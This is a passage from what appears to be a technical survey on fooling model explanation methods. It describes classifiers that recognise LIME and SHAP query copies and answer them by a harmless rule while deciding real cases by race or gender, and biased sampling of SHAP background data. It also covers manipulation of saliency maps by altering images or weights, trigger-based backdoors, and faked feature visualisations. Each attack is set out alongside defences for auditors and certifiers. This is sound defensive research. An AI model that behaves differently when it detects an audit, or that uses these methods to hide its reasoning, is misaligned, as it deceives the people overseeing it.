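Here $f$ is the biased rule, $\psi$ is a harmless rule that ignores race and gender, and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{dist}}$ is the distribution of real inputs. A detector, itself a trained classifier, predicts whether an input is real. The design has a precedent in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) recall in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*. Volkswagen's cars recognised test conditions and temporarily behaved as the regulations required.

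LIME's coefficients depend on the model only through its outputs on the altered copies $z$. If the detector recognises all the copies, the model outputs $\psi(z)$ for each one, as would a model that applied the harmless rule to everyone. LIME therefore explains both models identically. The fit error, which LIME uses to measure faithfulness, is also identical, so it doesn't reveal the difference between them.

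SHAP is harder to deceive because its attributions must add up to the difference between the person's actual score and the average score on the background data. The biased rule produces the actual score, so the harmless rule does not fully determine the attributions. Suppose the biased rule gives a person a 1 because of race, the only background input scores 0 under both rules, and the detector recognises every mixture of the two inputs. The attributions must still add up to 1, even though the harmless rule scores every mixture.

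If the harmless feature also differs between the person and the background, and the harmless rule would also give the person a 1, the harmless feature receives the whole attribution of 1 and race receives 0. If the harmless feature instead has the same value in both, and the harmless rule gives every mixture a 0, the score reaches 1 only when all the features that differ have the person's values. With ten such features, the Shapley formula gives each of them 1/10, including race, so the deception spreads the attribution across the features but does not remove race from the explanation.

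*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the deceptive classifier and the openly biased one as members of the same Rashomon set, a group of models that make nearly the same predictions on real data. An accuracy test on real data therefore cannot distinguish them, however large the test is.

### The experiments

Slack and colleagues used three datasets. COMPAS contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores from a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime contains data on American communities, and German Credit contains data on loan applicants. The biased rules were crude. The one for COMPAS predicted a high risk for every African-American defendant and a low risk for everyone else.

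For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the harmless rule used one or two invented features uncorrelated with race. With two features, it output 1 if exactly one of them was 1. For German Credit, it used a real feature, loan payments relative to income. The team built the classifiers on 90% of each dataset and explained their predictions on the remaining 10%.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
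|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6,172 defendants | 1,994 communities | 1,000 applicants |
| Feature behind the biased rule | race | share of white residents | gender |
| LIME: harmless feature takes first place | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP: sensitive feature displaced, one harmless feature | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP: sensitive feature displaced, two harmless features | 67% | 71% | – |
| Agreement with the biased rule, classifier built for LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
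| Agreement with the biased rule, classifier built for SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The deception works less well on SHAP with two harmless features than with one, which fits the way SHAP divides a score among features. Slack and colleagues point out that when no single feature is the most informative, SHAP's requirement that attributions add up to a fixed total tends to spread them over several features, so race may still rank as the most important.

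A classifier built to deceive SHAP also makes some decisions the developer didn't want. SHAP's altered copies resemble real inputs more closely than LIME's do, so the detector misclassifies some real cases as copies, and the classifier applies the harmless rule to them. On Communities and Crime, a quarter of the decisions differed from those the developer wanted, while none did when the classifier was built to deceive LIME.

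For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave the openly biased classifier a coefficient of −0.42 for race, 0.0 for the invented feature, and an average of 0.0 for the other features. This was correct, since the classifier used only race. For the deceptive classifier, the coefficient was 0.0 for race and 0.42 for the invented feature. That classifier still decided real cases by race, but its output on the altered copies varied with the invented feature instead, so the best-fitting linear model had no slope for race. A model that ignored race would also have produced a race coefficient of 0.0, so the likelihood ratio of this result between the two models is 1.

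With SHAP the certifier has a better chance, provided that the applicant does not choose the cases. On COMPAS, the attack with one harmless feature failed to displace race for 16% of defendants. If a certifier drew 20 defendants at random, the probability of finding at least one of them would be

$$1 - 0.84^{20} \approx 0.97$$

An applicant who picks the 20 can leave those defendants out. Drawing more cases would not have helped on Communities and Crime, where the attack displaced the sensitive feature every time.

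### How far the result carries

These classifiers are artificial. Nobody would deploy a credit model that looks only at gender, and a meaningless invented feature would stand out in an applicant's documentation. The German Credit experiment is somewhat more realistic because its harmless feature was plausible and already in the data. The crude rules also make the failure more striking, since race should be easiest to detect when it alone determines the prediction. Still, the experiments do not show how well a developer could hide a feature that has a modest influence alongside many others.

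A certifier can still see the decisions of a classifier built to deceive LIME and SHAP. If the classifier labels every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, comparing decisions between the two groups reveals the disparity without any explanation. Explanations matter more when nobody knows in advance which feature to compare, or when a difference between groups might have an acceptable cause.

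The deception depends on how accurately the detector identifies altered copies. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered copies the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME still ranked race first when the detector was poor, but was very vulnerable once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45, though more gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

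*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. LIME failed sharply above 0.75, and SHAP failed gradually from about 0.5. The replication mostly used the original code, so it is better evidence that the result is reproducible than that it is general. SHAP did worse in ten experiments in *Rule of Thumb*. In nine of them, LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases. At a 5% rate, checking 20 random cases would expose the classifier with a probability of only about 0.64.

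Changing the explanation method's settings does little to stop these attacks. Slack and colleagues varied how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance and how distance is measured, and the attack on LIME worked equally well. They built the attack on SHAP for background data made of 10 cluster centres, but it worked just as well with 5 or 15. A background of zeros made it stronger.

Classifiers built to deceive LIME were ineffective against SHAP, so a certifier who runs both methods would expose a classifier built for LIME alone. Classifiers built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. These experiments all used tabular data. Altered copies would probably be even easier to recognise with photographs, where LIME greys out patches.

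A model can also mislead LIME and SHAP without its developer intending it. Training does little to determine how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, so even a model built in good faith may respond to the grey patches or impossible feature combinations these methods create in ways that are irrelevant to its behavior on normal inputs. Rawal and colleagues make this point about the use of SHAP in science, where the resulting attributions could be arbitrary.

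### Detecting the deception

A deceptive classifier answers altered copies by a different rule from the one it uses for real inputs, and an auditor can look for the inconsistency. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, do this with real inputs that the auditor collects. The auditor records the classifier's answers to them, then takes a further query, finds its 15 nearest neighbours among the real inputs and computes

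$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{same}}$ measures the distance to the neighbours that received the same answer as the query, and $d_{\text{other}}$ measures the distance to those that received a different one. The score is low when the query's answer differs from the answers given to the inputs closest to it. If altered copies score much lower overall than fresh real inputs, the auditor has grounds to suspect that the classifier applies one rule to real inputs and another to altered copies.

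On the same three datasets, Carmichael and Scheirer summarised the gap between copies and real inputs as a single number, which should be high for a deceptive classifier. With SHAP, it was between −0.05 and 0.00 for honest classifiers (here, ones that use the biased rule openly) and between 0.12 and 0.25 for deceptive ones. With LIME, the honest classifiers reached 0.11 and the deceptive ones started at 0.12. A threshold between those two values separates the groups perfectly on these datasets, but the numbers varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between trials, and a certifier with a new dataset would not know where to put the threshold. LIME's altered copies are also so unrealistic that even an honest classifier produces odd outputs for them.

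The auditor can use the same score to repair an explanation by discarding altered copies with suspicious answers and generating new ones until there are enough. Carmichael and Scheirer checked the result by correlating the explanation's ranking of features with the features that the classifier actually used. For LIME on COMPAS with two harmless features, the deception had lowered this correlation from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair restored it to 0.31. The repair fell short in one case, Communities and Crime with one harmless feature, where LIME's repaired explanations ranked race second more often, but not first.

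The auditor needs realistic data, which can be expensive or hard to collect, although the score lost little accuracy with only a tenth of the COMPAS data. Detection also takes many queries, and results varied noticeably until the number of altered copies passed about 1,000. A burst of strange queries could alert the developer. Carmichael and Scheirer did not cover a developer who uses the deceptive rule only occasionally, but they cite Schneider and colleagues' finding that such manipulation can be hard to detect.

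Chauhan and colleagues multiply each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined method identified race in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which its success rate fell more gradually than LIME's. They acknowledge that they tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP separately. Multiplication also seems the wrong choice for a certifier, because if a developer has reduced race's LIME value to zero, the product is zero whatever its SHAP value. It would be safer to investigate any feature that either method ranks highly.

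### Staying close to real inputs

Another defence is to make the altered copies more realistic, so that the detector has more trouble telling them from real data. Carmichael and Scheirer review three such methods. Neighborhood SHAP draws its background data from people similar to the one it explains. This weakens the attack, but it is unclear whether the attributions keep the properties that SHAP guarantees. CLIME, a version of LIME, uses rules to exclude impossible combinations of values, but experts have to write the rules by hand and the data must be discrete. EMaP alters inputs in directions chosen to preserve the overall shape of the data. All three methods reduce the difference that the deceptive classifier exploits, but a better detector might still find what remains.

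*Rule of Thumb* avoids altered inputs altogether. It takes a set of real inputs with the model's outputs $C(x)$ and learns one function $g_j$ per feature, such that for any group $J$ of features

$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} g_j(x_j) + G\Bigr)$$

$G$ is a constant, and $F$ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1 when the model is a classifier. The attribution $g_j(x_j)$ measures how much a guess at the output should change once the value of feature $j$ is known. Because the method never queries the model on an altered copy, the harmless rule can hardly affect the attributions. In each of the ten experiments with deceptive classifiers, the method ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases, and in six of them it did so in every case.

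Real inputs can also help to judge an explanation supplied by someone else. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) test how well the model's output can be predicted from real cases that are similar in the features the explanation ranks highest. In ten tests with deceptive classifiers, explanations that named the sensitive feature scored at least 0.95, and those that named a harmless one scored at most 0.77. Two established quality measures instead change the features marked as important or unimportant and record how much the output moves. They failed in half of their tests because they query the model on altered inputs, so the same trick works on them. A certifier should therefore not accept a good score on such a measure as independent support for LIME or SHAP.

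A method that uses only real inputs can give attributions to a feature that predicts the output without influencing it. If every wolf in the data stands in snow, snow predicts the answer "wolf" whether the classifier uses the snow or the animal. *Rule of Thumb* can even give attributions to features that the model never receives. To get such attributions for a résumé filter, Rawal and colleagues added the candidates' race, gender and political orientation to the data.

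In one experiment, researchers altered a diabetes dataset so that age had no correlation with the disease, then trained a model on it. *Rule of Thumb* gave age a negligible attribution, while SHAP and LIME gave it some importance. SHAP and LIME were misleading for someone studying diabetes, but they may have been right about whether the model responds to age, which is what a certifier wants to know.

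Testing whether the classifier relies on snow requires showing it a wolf on grass, which is unlike anything in the data. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model reasons fairly, because data on what happened cannot show what would have happened to the same person with a different race without assumptions about causes. This is a strong reason not to rely on real inputs alone, but it is less decisive against a certifier who can create realistic test cases, such as staged photographs, that a detector could not easily distinguish from normal use.

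### Selecting the background data

An applicant can also manipulate SHAP without changing the model, as Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*. In their scenario, an auditor has found that a model favours one group, and the company replies that the difference has an acceptable cause. For a job that requires carrying heavy objects, for instance, a model might select on muscle mass, which is correlated with sex. The auditor uses SHAP to find out how much of the difference comes from sex itself.

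The auditor explains the model's scores for people from the disadvantaged group against a background of people from the favoured group, then averages the attributions for each feature. These averages add up to the difference in mean score between the groups. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample from each group. It honestly draws the sample of people whose scores will be explained, but chooses who goes into the background sample.

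The average attribution of the sensitive feature $s$ then approaches

$$\Phi_s = \sum_j \omega_j\, \Phi_s(z_j)$$

where $\Phi_s(z_j)$ is the attribution with person $z_j$ as the only background, and $\omega_j$ is the probability that the company selects that person. Suppose half of the favoured group would give sex an attribution of −0.4 and the other half would give it 0. An honest sample yields −0.2 on average. If the company draws three quarters of its sample from the second half, the average is −0.1. If both halves receive the same scores from the model, an auditor who compares only scores will notice nothing, and the attribution that sex has lost moves to other features.

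Laberge and colleagues solved an optimisation problem to find sampling probabilities that shrink the sensitive feature's attribution while keeping the scores in the sample close to those of the whole group. They ran 46 attacks on models for four datasets, with samples of 200 people. The attacks reduced the attribution by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank's marketing data, and about 50% on Communities and Crime and on Adult Income, a set of census records. In one Adult Income example, gender fell from the most negative attribution to sixth place.

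The auditor in these experiments had the model's scores for everyone and tested whether the samples matched them. As designed, the tests raised false alarms on at most 5% of honest samples, but they consistently missed the fraud. Repeatedly drawing honest random samples and submitting the most favourable one was less effective, because the averages of such samples stay close to the true value. An applicant who only reruns the software to get a better result therefore has less influence than one who selects the data deliberately.

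The attack hides one sensitive feature at a time, and the results for hiding several are only preliminary. It applies to the common version of SHAP, which combines features from different people without regard to how those features are related. Laberge and colleagues left versions that account for those relationships to future work. The attack's most important limit is that the auditor could compare only the scores, because the company kept the other features of the full dataset private.

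### When the certifier runs the method

If the applicant runs the explanation method, it can submit a forged explanation. A cryptographic proof that the applicant computed the explanation correctly would rule out forgery, but it would not stop either attack above, because in both the software computes everything correctly. Having the regulator or auditor run the method is also not enough by itself, since they already do so in both scenarios.

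A post-hoc explanation is more useful as evidence when the applicant cannot predict the certifier's queries. If the certifier keeps the choice of explanation method secret until the model is final, a dishonest developer has to prepare for several methods. Realistic test cases also make the queries harder to detect. Access to the source code would help too, because the classifier that Slack and colleagues describe contains a detector for such queries and a second rule for answering them, and an inspector could find both and ask about them. However, a single network trained to behave the same way might have no separate detector to find.

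Having the certifier supply the data makes a larger difference. Using its own background data prevents the attack described by Laberge and colleagues, and choosing at random which predictions to explain makes the certifier more likely to detect an imperfect attack on SHAP. Certifiers seldom have a suitable dataset of their own, so the next best option is to sample at random from all of the applicant's data.

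Lafargue and colleagues studied what happens when the applicant draws the sample instead. They tested a fairness measure rather than SHAP. The measure is the rate of favourable decisions in the less favoured group divided by the rate in the other group, and 0.8 is a common minimum. On Adult Income, the true ratio was 0.30. Without failing any of seven statistical tests, a dishonest applicant could raise it to 0.54 with samples containing 10% of the data, but only to 0.42 with 20% samples. On a set of bank account records, the ratio rose from 0.35 to 1 with the smaller samples and to 0.80 with the larger ones. The manipulation sometimes succeeded even though the authority could compare the sample with the full dataset. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors use large samples and several different tests, and that they not let the audited party select the sample.

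Rawal and colleagues note in *Rule of Thumb* that Article 74 of the EU's AI Act lets regulators see a system's test data and outputs, but does not always let them obtain outputs for new inputs. Without new outputs, regulators cannot run LIME or SHAP and have to rely on methods that use existing records. A certifier whose approval the applicant needs can require query access. Even then, testing on a random sample of the applicant's data protects only against selection after the data were collected. For example, if the applicant never photographed a helicopter against an unusual sky, no sample of its data will contain one.

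## Changing gradient-based saliency maps by altering the weights or the input

The attacks on LIME and SHAP work because both methods query the model on altered copies of the input, which software can recognise. The plain gradient uses only the real input, but someone who controls the image can still change a gradient-based saliency map without changing the prediction, by altering the image too slightly for a viewer to notice. A developer can also fine-tune the network to change its maps on every image while keeping its accuracy about the same.

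### Altering the image

Let $F(x)$ be the network's outputs for all classes and $h(x)$ the saliency map for an image $x$. The attacker picks a target map $h^*$ and looks for an image $x'$ close to $x$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^*\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x') - F(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, solved this optimisation problem by adjusting the pixels of $x$ in many small steps. They attacked six explanation methods on the VGG-16 network, including the gradient, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, using 100 ImageNet images for each.

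The target was the map of another image, so a dog photograph might get the map of a cat photograph. The manipulated images looked like the originals, and their maps closely matched the targets. The predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the output vector typically changed by about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had earlier searched for the largest possible change in the map while limiting how much any pixel value could change and keeping the predicted class fixed. They used SqueezeNet and 512 ImageNet images. As a control, they also randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. Fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after this random noise. The overall shape of the map mostly survived the noise, but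 not the deliberate attacks. In one attack, the map of a correctly classified truck shifted to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

These attackers needed the network's weights, but *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack that works without them. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends targeted manipulation to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

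An attacker has to alter each image separately, which limits the threat this attack poses to a certifier. An applicant that supplies the images could have altered all of them, but it cannot alter photographs that the certifier takes and feeds to the network.

### Kinks in the score

Suppose a helicopter detector scores a picture by the clearer of two parts, so $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the clarity of the rotor and $x_2$ that of the tail boom. At $(0.50, 0.49)$ the score is 0.50 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. If the tail boom becomes clearer by 0.02, the score rises by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes $(0, 1)$, which moves the whole attribution from the rotor to the tail boom.

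A network of rectifiers has a vast number of such kinks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the network's score is linear between kinks, so the gradient is constant there and jumps at each kink.

Gradient-based saliency maps are easier to change on large images because many tiny changes to the input add up. In a one-layer model that Ghorbani and colleagues analysed, the effect of the worst small perturbation on the gradient is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has a fixed length and the weights are spread evenly over $d$ inputs, that sum grows as $\sqrt{d}$, so it is about seven times larger for a colour image 224 pixels wide than for one 32 pixels wide. This fits their finding that CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, was harder to attack than ImageNet.

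Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the explanation methods are not broken. Each map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at its own image, but that sensitivity changes abruptly between the two images. A certifier should therefore treat a single gradient map as a finding about one exact array of pixels, and that finding may not hold even for the next frame of the same video.

One remedy is to round off the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map on a copy of the network in which a smooth function replaces each rectifier:

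$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

The smoothed function is close to the original rectifier when $\beta$ is large and bends more gently when $\beta$ is small. They proved that, as an image moves along a surface of constant score, the direction of the gradient changes by at most $\beta C$ times the distance travelled, where $C$ depends on the weights. With $\beta = 1$, the gradient in the rotor example goes from $(0.5025, 0.4975)$ to $(0.4975, 0.5025)$, so the attack barely changes the map. In the experiments, smoothing recovered the original maps, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less effective.

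Smoothing relies on the assumption that the rounded network is a fair substitute for the real one. In the example, it splits the credit evenly between the parts, although the real score depends on only one. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that gradient maps with a small $\beta$ resemble those of Guided Backpropagation, which largely reproduces the input image regardless of the weights. A certifier who accepts smoothed maps should therefore run the weight-randomisation test on them too.

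*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers a firmer guarantee that no perturbation of the image within a stated radius can alter the certified map, but this does not cover changes to the weights. Certification also does not make the map right. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that a map can be very stable and still point to a misleading region.

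### Altering the weights

The developer's version of the attack searches over weights instead of pixels. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, started from a trained network $F$ and fine-tuned a copy $\tilde F$, with maps $\tilde h$, to minimise

$$\sum_i \|\tilde F(x_i) - F(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|\tilde h(x_i) - h^*\|^2$$

over the training images $x_i$. Their target was a picture of the number 42, the same for every input. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. On test images that the fine-tuning had never used, the SSIM between the manipulated maps and the 42 was about 0.8. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 94.7% to 94.5% at worst, and on CIFAR-10 from 92.5% to 91.5%. A single network could produce false maps for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients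 all at once.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already done this to large ImageNet networks, using the ordinary classification loss in place of the first term. One attack moved the maps' highlights to the border of the image, and another reduced the saliency of the pixels that had originally ranked highest. The most ambitious attack swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" in composite pictures that contained both. The table gives their results for attacks on Grad-CAM, based on success thresholds they set themselves.

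| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original network | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Map moved to the frame: success | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 71.5% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Top pixels suppressed: success | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 72.1% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| Maps swapped: success for elephant / fire engine | 1.0% / 70.0% | 76.0% / 87.5% | 4.0% / 0.0% |
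| Accuracy afterwards | 71.2% | 75.9% | 71.7% |

In these attacks on Grad-CAM and LRP, accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. A certifier who sees only the final network cannot tell that it was slightly more accurate before the attack.

Fine-tuning might have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps could be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this on DenseNet121 by disturbing parts of 10,000 images in the order given by each map. When they followed the original network's map, the scores of both networks fell in almost the same way, so the manipulated network still relied on much the same parts of the image. When they followed the manipulated network's map, the scores fell less than with a random order, so that map was wrong.

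Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomisation test, so a method's dependence on the weights does not protect against a developer who chooses them. Adding noise to the weights did not expose the manipulation either, but using a second explanation method sometimes would have. Heo and colleagues' frame attack against LRP on VGG19 succeeded for 87.5% of images with LRP but only 0.8% with Grad-CAM. However, their swap attack against LRP on the same network also changed the Grad-CAM maps for "elephant" in 96.5% of cases.

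*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists averaging several explanation methods as a defence. This assumes that the attacker has targeted only one method, but the network that Anders and colleagues built targets three.

The survey also covers backdoors, which make the manipulation depend on a trigger in the input. Viering and colleagues trained a network whose Grad-CAM map changed only when a particular sticker appeared in the picture, while the predicted class remained "otter". Noppel and colleagues used a trigger that changed the prediction but left the map looking normal. Baniecki and Biecek found no defence that clearly addressed such attacks. Randomly sampling ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor, because none would contain the trigger.

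*DiffGradCAM* (2025) trained networks to produce saliency maps that highlight the image's edges but are as spread out as normal ones, so checking only the spread would not reveal the manipulation.

### Directions that the data leave free

An example with two variables shows why changing a model's weights can alter its saliency map without reducing its accuracy. Let $x_1$ measure how clear the helicopter's shape is and $x_2$ how blurred the sky around it is, and suppose that the two are equal in every real photograph. Detector A computes $f_A = x_2$ and relies only on the sky, while detector B computes $f_B = x_1$ and relies only on the shape. They give the same score to every real photograph, but their gradients are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$.

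Here both gradients are truthful. A dishonest developer could instead build detector C:

$$f_C = x_2 + \varepsilon \sin\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

On the line the sine is zero, so C also agrees with A and B on every photograph. Its gradient there is $(1, 0)$, the same as B's, but its score never differs from A's by more than 0.01 on any input. If a certifier staged a picture of a clear helicopter against an unblurred sky, the input $(1, 0)$, B would score it 1 and C would score it about 0. C relies on the sky but has the gradient of a detector that relies on the shape. Integrated gradients with the baseline $(0, 0)$ are wrong in the same way, because the path from the baseline to the photograph runs along the line.

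Real images give a developer far more freedom to change the saliency map. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but photographs vary in many fewer ways, and most pixel changes produce noise instead of another plausible picture. Training determines how the score changes along the directions in which real data vary, but barely constrains how it changes in other directions.

Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier and any target map there is a second classifier that gives the same output on all the data, and whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most

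$$\frac{d}{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of inputs and $d$ the number of directions in which the data vary. The bound applies in coordinates aligned with the data and to values scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For Fashion-MNIST they worked with 30 directions and 784 pixels, which gives a bound of about 0.04. The proof assumes that the data really do lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, and it shows only that the second classifier exists. Fine-tuning finds an approximation to it.

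The same trick works on their example of a simple credit model, in which a bank's score has a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a tax feature, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds $1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax})$ to the score. That term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, and gender's share of the total has fallen from 90% to less than 0.1%.

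Another loophole lets a developer change saliency maps without changing the model's probabilities on any input. Most classifiers turn class scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Adding the same function $t(x)$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of $t$ to any map of a single score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points this out, and much saliency software explains single scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates it with Grad-CAM on a picture of a football, where the maps of the scores were badly distorted but the maps of the probabilities did not change. Certifiers can close this loophole by asking for maps of the probability or of the difference between two scores. Maps of the probability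 have a drawback, since the gradient of a probability close to 1 is nearly zero.

### Projecting the gradient

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which the data vary. In the credit example, this projected gradient is about $(0.90, 0.09, 0.03)$ both before and after the manipulation, so gender reappears in the map, with 88% of the total. Attacks aimed directly at the projected maps were much less successful.

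Projecting the gradient requires an estimate of those directions. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set, which assumes that the neighbours are slight variations of the image. That assumption failed for CIFAR-10, so they trained a separate network to learn the directions, and the procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They left larger datasets such as ImageNet to future work. An applicant who supplies the data for this step can also influence the estimated directions.

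A more basic problem for a certifier is that projection can hide which feature a model relies on. In the helicopter example, it turns the gradients of A, B and C all into $(0.5, 0.5)$, which removes the deception but also the difference between relying on the helicopter and relying on the sky. Gender reappeared in the credit example because it varies independently of income in the data. A shortcut that always accompanies the real object does not vary independently of it, so the projected map cannot separate the two.

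SmoothGrad does use gradients at points off the line, because it averages over noisy copies of the input. With noise of standard deviation 0.02 on both variables, it gives detector C a map of about $(0.02, 0.98)$, which correctly identifies the sky. This works only if the noise is wider than the developer's ripple, and a developer who knows the noise level could make the ripple wider. But when Heo and colleagues manipulated a real network, VGG19, it lost around 10% of top-5 accuracy before the SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false.

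Training can also restrict the directions in which a gradient is free to vary. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) penalises the part of a network's gradient that points away from the data. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) shows that gradients lie along the data exactly when the model is robust to changes that lead away from the data. Both approaches need the developer to cooperate, so they are more useful for helping honest applicants than for constraining dishonest ones.

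### Manipulated feature visualisations

Developers can manipulate feature visualisations as well as attributions. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible, and engineers use it to illustrate what the unit detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to make these images show whatever a developer chooses.

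In the first, they wired six units together so that the final unit responds to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a doughnut. One of the six is a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. It shuts off the doughnut signal for photographs and the feather signal for synthetic images, much like the two-rule classifier that deceives LIME and SHAP, except that this one is built into the network. Replacing every visualisation in the last layer of Inception-V1 reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

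The second method needs no classifier. Visualisations activate units much more strongly than photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters that activate only above the level photographs reach. In ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

They then examined an unmanipulated network, Inception-V1. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network processes cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation's activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

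Geirhos and colleagues also proved that reading the images better would not solve the problem in general. Suppose an engineer knows exactly which inputs activate a unit most and least, and how strongly. For an arbitrary neural network, no method of predicting the unit's response to other inputs has a better worst-case guarantee than always guessing the midpoint between those two activations. They recommend feature visualisations for exploring a network, not for confirming a claim about it, and consider them unreliable for a regulator who did not train the model.

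### The same effects without bad faith

An engineer can change a saliency map by accident, for instance by shifting all the pixel values by a constant. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) compares two equivalent MNIST networks, one with pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The gradients are identical, but gradient times input gives different maps. A white pixel has the value 1 in the first coding and 0 in the second, so in the second it receives no attribution, whatever its gradient. Integrated gradients also gives different maps if the baseline is zero in both codings, but not if it is a black image in both.

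Safety measures can alter the maps too. An applicant may use adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small hostile changes to its input. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that this acts like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which tends to push many of them to zero. The noisy map of an ordinary ResNet50 becomes clean and sparse. The training may well improve the network, but the penalty would apply equally to a detector that relies on the sky, so a clean map is weak evidence that a detector relies on the helicopter.

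*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that the cleaner maps can also be less stable, and restores some stability by smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that the learning rate, the size of the training steps, also affects how easily small input changes alter the saliency maps.

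Some of what a saliency map shows is due to chance. Anders and colleagues point out that training leaves the gradient's unconstrained components essentially random. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) separates attributions into a part along the data and a part perpendicular to it, and finds visible structure only in the part along the data. The balance between the two shifts during training and, slightly, with the random seed. An engineer who trains ten networks and submits the one with the most sensible maps is therefore selecting partly on random variation.

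Tuning a network until its saliency maps look right comes closest to the deliberate attack. Heo and colleagues moved maps to the frame of the image by penalising the squared difference between the map and a mask marking the frame. An engineer who wants a detector to rely on the helicopter might add the same penalty with a mask around the helicopter.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested training methods that use such expert-drawn masks. The methods improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. But how far the attributions moved towards the marked regions did not correspond strongly to how well the networks generalised.

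If the training objective includes the saliency map, a detector that relies on the sky can learn to produce the right map as well as a sound detector can, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. A certifier should therefore ask whether the applicant used saliency maps to train or select the network, and can check the training code for a penalty on the maps.

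## When attribution methods disagree about the same prediction

Two attribution methods can rank the features of one prediction differently even when nobody has manipulated the model, the input or the data. This can happen even with a model that just multiplies two numbers, $f(x) = x_1 x_2$. For the input $(2, 3)$, the output is 6.

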